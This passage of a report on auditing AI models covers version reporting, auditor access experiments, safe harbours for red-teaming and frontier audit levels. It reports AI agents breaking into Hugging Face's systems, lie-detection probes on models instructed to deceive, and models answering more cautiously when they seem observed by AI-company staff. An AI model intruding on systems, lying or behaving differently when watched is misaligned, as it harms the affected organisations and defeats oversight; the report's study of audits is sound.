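| Produce solutions that people can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only without the versioning problem | Sufficient |
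| Compare models | Only without the versioning and credit assignment problems | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only without all three problems | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from internal activity | Not sufficient | Sometimes sufficient |

The first row covers existence proofs, in which a single example establishes the conclusion. If a chatbot gave one user dangerous advice, it was capable of doing so, even if the provider later changes it. The second row covers work such as mathematical proofs, which stay correct after the model that produced them is no longer available. Neither kind of result shows how often the model would succeed or fail.

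Most of the audits described so far report rates or compare models, so they fall under the rows where a closed model is sufficient only in principle. Applied strictly, the framework would rule out much of the auditing the public most needs. But Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally use the systems people actually use. An auditor cannot learn what ChatGPT told its users about abortion law by testing an open-weight model. The credit assignment problem also matters less in such a study, because users receive the output of the whole product. The versioning problem remains, so the auditor has to present the result as a measurement of one product on specific dates.

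For other research, Michaelov and colleagues recommend open-weight models wherever possible. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, likewise urge psychologists to prioritize open models. One objection is that large models need expensive hardware and technical skill. Michaelov and colleagues reply that researchers can use open-weight models cheaply on other companies' computers, and that doing so solves the versioning problem.

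*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight open models through one commercial host between May 30 and June 11, 2026. The host withdrew four of them on July 15. By August 17, it no longer offered 10 of the 15 models named in the paper, which include those that Sarkar tried but left out of the main results. Sarkar also could not verify that the host had served the models it claimed to serve. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still run an open model, but not necessarily with the host's exact settings. Researchers who need continued access to a model therefore have to keep the weights themselves and record how they ran it.

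Sarkar at least saved 293 raw outputs, which other researchers can still use to check much of the analysis. Saving outputs also helps with closed models, because readers can look for mistakes in the scoring and statistics, though they can't use saved outputs to find out how a model would answer a new question.

### What reporting checklists require

Authors can at least describe precisely what they used, and medical researchers have written several checklists for this purpose. TRIPOD-LLM, published in July 2024, adapts a guideline for reporting medical prediction models to language models. MI-CLEAR-LLM followed in September 2024 and sets out a minimum for studies that measure a model's accuracy in healthcare. Its latest version, *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025), asks authors to state:

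- the model's name, developer and version, ideally down to the dated release
- the date of the queries, if the model is closed
- whether they used a chat window, an API or their own computer, and any known features around the model, such as a system prompt or memory of earlier chats
- the full text of representative prompts, ready for others to copy
- settings that affect randomness, the number of attempts, and how they combined several answers
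- any overlap between the test questions and the model's training data

The date matters because a chat window labelled "GPT-4o" may be running any of several releases. The newer *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) also covers the exact version and gives "GPT-5-2025-08-07" as an example of a full identifier.

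Few authors have provided this much detail. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) checked 246 radiology studies published between November 30, 2022 and the end of 2024 against items from TRIPOD-LLM and the original MI-CLEAR-LLM.

| Information | Studies that gave it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Full prompts | 41.1% |
| Date of access | 35.8% |
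| Exact version | 27.6% |
| Whether they used an API | 25.2% |
| Number of attempts | 22.8% |
| Temperature or similar settings | 16.7% |

Reporting did not improve after the TRIPOD-LLM checklist appeared, and the share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence that the checklist failed, because the later group covers only the five months after its publication, and researchers had probably finished much of the work before they could have read it.

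More recent reviews suggest that problems persist, though they cover few studies. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) found eight studies of such chatbots, of which one cited TRIPOD-LLM and none gave its prompts in full. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine and found that authors often left out details of the model and prompts.

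When a provider does not disclose a model's exact version, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) recommends reporting the provider's own version label, the range of dates, and any changes the provider announced during the study. It also recommends keeping transcripts where possible and stating as a limitation that the provider did not guarantee a stable version.

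Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require exact model versions, just as clinical studies have to report the lot numbers of drugs. Readers would then know which model produced a result, although they still could not run a model that had been retired. Angermeir and colleagues would also not have had to guess which version of GPT-4 to use.

### Authors who cannot name the model

Researchers also use AI to write and edit their papers, and journals have separate rules for this. Claudia Taubenheim, a research integrity consultant to journals, writes in *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* that most publishers allow AI for light editing if authors disclose it. They do not accept an AI as a co-author, and the human authors remain responsible for the text.

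A paper can disclose its use of an AI tool without identifying the model. Bellali, Karagkounis and colleagues (2026), in *Work Engagement, Burnout, and Self-Care Index Scores*, surveyed nursing staff at six Greek hospitals. They used ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026 to restructure, draft and refine text, including the wording of their findings. They say they kept no complete log, so they cannot reliably identify which version they used for all of this work. They also used Grammarly, without giving its version. The paper does describe its statistical software in detail, including the version number of NumPy (2.3.5), a package for numerical calculations.

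The missing version does not affect the survey's numbers, because neither tool collected the data or performed the main statistical analyses. It would matter to someone studying whether a particular model tends to strengthen or weaken claims when it edits scientific text. The statement is also more candid than many. Wolfrath and colleagues want published research to give exact model versions. They give one for the GPT-4o model that extracted their data, but they identify the tools that helped edit their paper only as "ChatGPT" and "Claude".

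Chat products and editing tools can make it hard to record which model was used. A user may work on a manuscript for months while the provider changes the model. An author can report using Grammarly on certain dates, but the supplier list from its owner, Superhuman, does not show which company's model suggested a given edit. The model behind an editing service can sometimes be identified. August and colleagues, for example, were able to report that the University of Michigan's private service ran on GPT-4o.

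Editing tools could solve most of the problem by labelling each suggestion with the model that made it, much as Facchini proposes for API responses, and letting users export the record. Until they do, journals that require the exact model version may be asking authors for information they don't have.

### Reasons not to disclose

Some authors may also prefer to keep their use of AI private. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) describes a study by Haley Lepp and Daniel Scott Smith of nearly 80,000 peer reviews from a large computer science conference. Lepp and Smith found evidence of bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken, and the release of ChatGPT only slightly changed how reviewers expressed that bias.

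Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 conference participants. Reviewers had noticed that unusual grammar was disappearing from papers. When they saw words common in chatbot text, such as "delve", some now guessed that the authors came from non-English-speaking countries. These guesses often came with stereotypes about scientists from particular countries.

Taubenheim cites a study in which readers rated the science in an abstract more highly when the same content was written in native-like rather than non-native English. Non-native authors therefore risk one kind of prejudice if they leave their English unedited and another if they edit it with AI. A disclosure statement would confirm a reviewer's suspicion that they had used AI.

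The evidence does not show how large this risk is. The interviews suggest how reviewers form their suspicions, but Lepp and Smith did not measure how much suspected AI use lowers a paper's score, or whether disclosure increases the effect. An experiment could test this by giving reviewers the same paper with and without a disclosure statement. Disclosure may also protect some authors, because detectors often flag text that a person wrote and an AI polished, and an author who has already declared the editing can better answer an accusation. Taubenheim suggests that non-native authors keep their first drafts and document all AI help.

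Wolfrath and colleagues propose that publishers record the model version and query date in a separate, structured field for each paper. Journals could record AI editing in a similar field and hide it from reviewers until they had submitted their scores. Later researchers would then know which tools the authors had used, and reviewers would have one less clue about where the authors came from.

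## An experiment on how much access an auditor needs

Auditors of closed models can see only the outputs, so they rely on the companies for any other information. Many auditors say that outputs are not enough, but companies answer that deeper access would expose trade secrets and private data. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets.

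Copying is another worry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders used an ordinary API to work out details of a model's design, extract its training data or train a cheaper imitation. Because these risks already exist with API access, they are a reason to monitor how people query a model as well as to hide its internals.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much each level of access improves an audit, and whether more queries or computing power can make up for missing access. The results depended heavily on what the auditor was looking for.

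### The case against black-box access

Casper and colleagues gave five reasons in 2024 why an auditor needs more than inputs and outputs:

- Nobody can try every input. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger.
- Outputs do not show which part of a system produced them.
- Results depend on the auditor's choice of queries. A developer who knows the test can correct the answers to it and leave the underlying flaw in place.
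- Explanations are unreliable. The reasons a language model gives for a decision often differ from how it made the decision, and methods that vary the input and watch the output can identify the wrong cause.
- Finding a failure does not show how to repair it. Developers can train the model on the failed examples, but such repairs may be shallow. Researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of some language models with a small number of harmful examples.

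An auditor with access to the full model can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer tried to remove.

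Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit users' politics. An auditor without internal access can only collect conversations in which it doesn't, but one with access can train a small program to distinguish conservative from liberal users using the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot adjust its answers to it. This evidence depends on the quality of the program, since a better one might have succeeded.

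To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest interfaces that let auditors run analyses without copying the weights, secure rooms on company premises, and confidentiality contracts like those of financial auditors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure, because some internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

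Cen had earlier co-written *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which treats black-box access as a minimum, partly because it works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be too little for a rigorous audit. Neither paper measured how much each further level of access adds to an audit.

Earlier experiments that Goyal and colleagues cite give mixed evidence on how much greater access helps auditors. In one exercise, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered an objective that researchers had hidden in the model, while a team with only API access did not. The exercise does not show how much the weights and the training data each contributed. In another study, lie detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without.

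### Three tasks and three resources

Goyal and colleagues used a probe in place of a human auditor. A probe is a small neural network trained for one task, such as spotting lies. They then varied three resources together:

- Access began with the model's output alone. The next level added the numerical scores or probabilities behind the output, and later levels added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output.
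- Data was the number of queries and answers the probe could use.
- Compute was the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

They trained and tested the probe 64 times for every combination, with different samples and random starting points.

| Task | Systems audited | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
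| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access to one hidden layer |

### Estimating a fairness gap

The classifiers in the first task made yes-or-no predictions from five invented features, one of which showed which of two groups a person belonged to. The researchers trained some classifiers to treat the groups alike and others to treat them differently. The probe estimated the demographic parity gap from a handful of answers, half from each group.

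With larger probes, going from the fewest to the most queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Full access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

An auditor can calculate a fairness gap from the outputs alone, but needs enough of them for a precise estimate. If the auditor subtracts one group's rate from the other's, and both rates are near 50%, the standard error is about 50 percentage points with two people per group and about 10 points with fifty.

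Facchini's audit and the larger hiring audits used thousands of queries per model, so their sampling error is small and internal access could improve their estimates even less. The result supports the hiring audits, which compared outputs without looking inside the models, but it applies only to measuring the size of a gap. An auditor who wants to know why a model prefers one group may still need to see more than its outputs.

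### Detecting substituted answers

A developer could also deceive the auditor. Suppose the auditor submits a loan application that the model would reject. The developer could find a similar application that the model accepts and return that acceptance instead. By doing this often enough, the developer could make a biased model look fair.

In the second task, the probe had to tell such answers from honest ones. The researchers chose each substitute to be as close as possible to the original input, with the opposite prediction and a similar level of confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

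With only the yes-or-no prediction, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer could be genuine, so the prediction alone gave the probe nothing to check. On average across all query counts and probe sizes, the numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing. The first layer probably helped because it still holds details of the input that later layers have discarded.

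These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that figure includes probes with very little data. Once the probe had access to more than the prediction, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

The experiment oddly assumes that a developer would swap the input but then give the auditor the true internal activity for the substitute. Goyal and colleagues argue that forging several layers would be harder than forging one answer, which is plausible, but they did not test it. An auditor of a publicly sold product can also ask the same question through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, which the probe could not do.

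### Detecting lies

The third task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions, and tested it on statements it had not been trained on.

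| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised average AUROC by at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

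The averages combine very different results for individual models. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral, where the score also kept rising with access to deeper layers. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing Gemma might therefore require too little access to audit Mistral.

### Trading one resource for another

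Goyal and colleagues describe the results as a surface, in which P is the best score a probe achieved with a given combination of resources:

P(access, queries, probe size)

A level curve joins combinations of access and queries that have the same P. If one point on the curve has high access and few queries, and another has low access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other without making the audit worse. In the lie-detection task, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.90 and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.92, so adding one layer raised the score slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts.

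A company that refuses to reveal hidden layers could offer more data instead, and the audit would be nearly as good. On average, though, no amount of data in the experiment brought a probe without hidden layers to the 0.98 achieved with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. At the lowest level of access, extra queries could not make a probe better than chance at detecting substituted answers. In a fairness audit, the auditor would lose little by giving up internal access and asking for more queries instead.

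Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules for auditors should specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. That principle seems right, but their estimates of how much one resource can substitute for another are much less dependable, because they come from conditions few auditors have. To train the fairness probe, for instance, the researchers needed 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps they already knew.

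### New kinds of lie

An auditor can easily produce labelled lies by telling a model to deceive. But people worry about the lies a model tells without being asked to, and the probes were poor at detecting those. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds.

Goyal and colleagues tested the probes in three situations. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a question after the user revealed a harmful purpose. In the second, a model under similar pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. In the third, a model playing a game claimed the opposite of what it usually says about itself. The probes did worst on the changed answers, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, which is no better than guessing.

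Giving the probe more access or more training data sometimes lowered its performance. On the changed answers, scores peaked when the probe had only word probabilities and fell as it gained access to hidden layers. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data slightly reduced performance on new kinds of lie while improving it on the kind the probe was trained on. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned details specific to one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive. The rough equivalence between 2,900 transcripts and one hidden layer therefore applies to a kind of lie for which the auditor already has examples.

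The experiment may also understate what black-box auditors can do. The text-only probe received a compressed count of the words and word fragments in each exchange, so it could not follow an argument or check a fact. A capable language model reading the same replies might detect more lies. Goyal and colleagues accept that other methods could do better with the same resources.

The experiment may also understate the value of deeper access. The probe could only read the model's internal activity. It could not train the model further, calculate attacks from its weights or inspect its training data, the advantages Casper and colleagues stress most. The published curves show the best of the 64 runs, judged on the test data. A real auditor would not have the correct answers needed to choose the best run and should expect lower scores.

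### The terms of one investigation

In practice, auditors usually negotiate their access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then agreed to an outside investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

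Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, attempts at concealment, collaboration between agents and, at OpenAI's request, the role of the test itself. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage to security, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

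The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires. The table compares these requirements with what the researchers had.

| Needed for a thorough investigation | What the researchers had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
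| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90% of the relevant activity by METR's estimate |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from reproducing the behaviour.

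METR's access improved during the investigation. The original plan allowed two days, and OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which favours the most incriminating cases. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a much broader set, and they substantially revised their report. They mostly gained outside-the-box access to records and staff, which Goyal and colleagues' experiment did not measure.

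METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this because they cannot see what was removed.

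METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. There was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out.

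### Auditors inside the company

The debate has since moved to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within an AI company for longer periods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development, and calls for evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing still holds.

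More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to disclose what access they had and on what terms, and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. Full editorial control is hard to reconcile with a company's right to remove any non-public information. A right to remove only specified secrets, with a third party to settle disputes, might satisfy both sides.

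OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Goyal and colleagues see a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outsiders with less access but more independence.

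### The price of queries

Uninvited auditors pay for their own queries, and the cost varies widely. Fang and colleagues could check whether a reseller was serving the right model for less than a dollar, whereas METR's six days would have cost about $400,000 without free credits. If queries can replace access, someone has to pay for them. A company that pays helps the auditor but also gains influence, because it can withdraw the funding.

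Providers usually charge by the token, and customers have to trust the provider's count. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, point out that a model can divide the same text into tokens in several ways. A dishonest provider could report a division with more tokens than the model used and charge more for the same text.

Their test requires grey-box access to the probabilities of possible next tokens. From these, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each answer and subtracts that number from the number reported. The difference, E, updates a running total M that starts at 1:

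new M = old M × (1 + λ × E)

The auditor chooses λ, which determines how strongly each answer affects M, and raises an alarm if M reaches 20. If the provider is honest, the differences average zero and M has no tendency to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If λ were 0.1 and every answer were one token too long, the alarm would come after 32 answers.

In tests with open-weight models, the method detected simulated overcharging within about 70 answers. The audit needs very few queries and one kind of internal information, the model's probabilities, which supports the case for matching access to the purpose of the audit. Auditors of closed models would still need the provider's cooperation to get these probabilities.

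### Terms of service and account suspension

An auditor who can pay for access may still not be allowed to test the model. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside research on safety and trustworthiness, so researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. For example, the terms forbid users to jailbreak a chatbot (get around its safety restrictions), even to test whether it would assist with a threat to national security. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often prohibited such research in 2024.

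An account suspension can end an audit that depends on repeated measurements, and the risk of suspension depends on what the audit tests. A test that changes only the name on a résumé resembles ordinary use and is unlikely to trigger a suspension, but an automated monitor can't distinguish a test for dangerous advice from an attempt to obtain it. Shayne Longpre, a researcher who has proposed protections for auditors, said in a 2024 talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that companies offered no good process or justification when they suspended an account over good-faith research.

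Some companies promise not to pursue people who report security flaws, but these promises did not generally cover research on bias or harmful advice. They could also be weak, because the company being audited could decide whether the auditor had acted in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* quotes a clause in which companies such as Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to make that decision.

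### A safe harbour for researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two voluntary commitments for companies. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided the researchers followed established practices for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The most important condition is that the company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

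Companies can reasonably object to a broad exemption, because someone looking for dangerous information can claim to be doing research. The proposal partly addresses this objection by protecting only researchers who follow disclosure rules. Someone would still have to judge individual cases. An outside judge would need time, but a company that suspects misuse may want to block an account at once.

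The nearest successor is the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which the security company HackerOne (2026) announced on January 20, 2026. Organisations that adopt this framework give researchers legal protection and clear authorisation to test their AI systems. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that it also covers research on safety and unexpected behaviour, which earlier promises about security often left out. But the framework is voluntary, so it does not help a researcher whose target has not adopted it.

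Government protection in the United States is narrower. In 2022, the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (August 2026) reported that none of ten state bills on advanced AI contained a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI models in their work. The bills regulate developers, not researchers, but Disclose.io warns that their wording could discourage legitimate research.

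A safe harbour would make black-box audits safer to conduct without giving auditors any more access. A protected researcher could test a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice and publish the results without the company's approval, but could not demand access to hidden layers, training data or incident records.

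## A proposal to audit AI developers as companies' accounts are audited

A financial auditor, unlike a researcher under a safe harbour, sees a company's confidential books and publishes an opinion on them for investors, who cannot see them. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed similar audits for developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

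The auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The proposal covers companies that develop closed models, but not those that only build products on them. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI systems or other products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

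### What the proposal borrows

Most of the design comes from financial auditing:

| Feature | In financial auditing | In the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Financial statements and the controls behind them | Misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence |
| Professional standards | A public board inspects and disciplines auditors | A similar board, with accredited auditors |
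| Independence | Limits on consulting and investments | Disclosed ties, cooling-off periods, and no direct shareholding by the lead auditor |
| Confidential access | Books, records and staff | Models, training logs, incident reports and staff |
| Graded assurance | "Limited" or "reasonable" | Four AI Assurance Levels |
| Public result | The auditor's report | A summary that the auditor confirms is fair, with the full report going to the company's board |

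The proposal takes the idea of repeated checks from product testing. Farmers, dairies and regulators each test milk separately, so one of them may catch contamination that another missed. The proposal would likewise combine periodic reviews of a company's management, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and continuous automated checks of anything that changes quickly, such as a model's behaviour through the API. Each certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depends on, and would cease to be valid when they changed. Facchini also proposes repeating an audit when the model changes.

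Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate report on one system can mislead readers about the rest of the company. A developer may control its public chatbot well but run a more dangerous version internally. It may secure its API but store the model's weights on a poorly protected server, from which a thief could copy them and run the model without safeguards.

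### What each assurance level lets a reader conclude

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The costs below are rough estimates, and the last column gives the outlook as of January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
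| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of logs, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
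| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A reader could conclude that a short search of one system found no sign of a particular danger, such as reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack. The danger might still exist, and the result provides little information about the company's other systems. Under some standards in other fields, such limited work would not count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues class METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first audits at this level. METR's later investigation at OpenAI is harder to place on the scale, because it combined deeper access with a much shorter visit.

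AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun some of the company's internal tests, compare its written policies with what staff describe, and check that customers receive the same model being audited. A reader of the audit report could conclude that the company followed its own procedures in the areas the auditors sampled. The audit should catch carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but it could miss a secret training run or a problem outside the sampled areas.

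At AAL-3, auditors also account for the company's use of computing power, which should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Readers of the audit could conclude that the auditors would probably have found most serious safety gaps and attempts to hide them. They might still doubt the result if they believed the company would cheat whenever it could, since sophisticated cheating could include tampering with the auditors' monitoring equipment.

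AAL-4 is for that reader, who might be a rival government checking compliance with a treaty. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. The reader could then rely on a finding that the company had kept to an agreed restriction, even if the company had tried hard to evade the checks. The only remaining ways to evade them should be methods their designers didn't know about, or flaws in well-studied cryptography.

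Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level would reliably expose deliberate deception. Financial audits have the same weakness, but the public often takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, a misunderstanding accountants call the "expectations gap". Stating the level on every report should narrow that gap if readers know what the levels mean.

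The scale also ties deeper access to longer, more expensive work, but Goyal and colleagues' experiment suggests that some questions need more queries rather than deeper access. An AAL-1 audit that runs many queries might therefore measure bias better than an AAL-3 audit focused on other work.

### Agreed rules and disputed measures

Accountants measure in money and follow detailed rules on, for example, when a sale counts as revenue. AI auditors have no common unit, so a score on one benchmark does not convert into a score on another. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI are detailed enough to audit against. Financial auditors can concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors, but AI auditors have yet to agree how large a change in a model must be to matter.

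Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest comparing AI audits with audits of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, a less flattering comparison than the one with financial audits. ESG audits can cover anything from carbon emissions to executive pay. Climate disclosures range from detailed figures to stock phrases to nothing at all, and auditors who apply such loose standards may certify a company's practices without improving them. The researchers recommend narrower questions, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of the US Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased.

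Written rules do not guarantee consistent audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. AI auditors will probably need training and peer review too, as well as better measures.

Company accounts describe a period that has ended, but a provider can change its model the day after an audit. Unlike a ledger, a model may also respond differently to an auditor than to other users. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab. Its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company.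 The effects were small on average, but an auditor could easily miss them because the newest models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the user.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that samples of ordinary use cannot reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor could both sample ordinary use and test for new problems in advance, but neither method shows how a model will behave in every situation.

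The analogy with financial audits works best for factual claims. An auditor can verify that a company ran the tests it reported, followed its rules for releasing a model and stored the weights securely. These checks don't require agreement on how to measure fairness. The analogy is much weaker when the auditor has to judge whether a model is fair, truthful or safe.

### Who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own financial auditors, so auditors have a reason to please them. The American energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion, and Andersen collapsed in the scandal. Brundage and colleagues also cite Wirecard, a German payments company, as a warning about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

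In response to Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. It restricted consulting by auditors, required audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of an audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that these inspections improved audits by driving weaker firms out of the market. But the board's inspectors have kept finding auditors who follow checklists mechanically and pay too little attention to detail.

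The evidence against letting companies pay their own auditors is stronger than the evidence for rotating auditors. In a two-year randomised trial that Raji and colleagues describe, environmental auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose an inspection station tend to choose a lenient one. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before, which supports rotation. However, new auditors have to learn how a company works, and studies of rotation in financial auditing have found mixed results.

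These safeguards are harder to apply to frontier AI, where there are few companies and few experts. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. If all clients paid equally, the firm would need this many to stay within the limit:

minimum number of clients = 1 ÷ maximum share of fees

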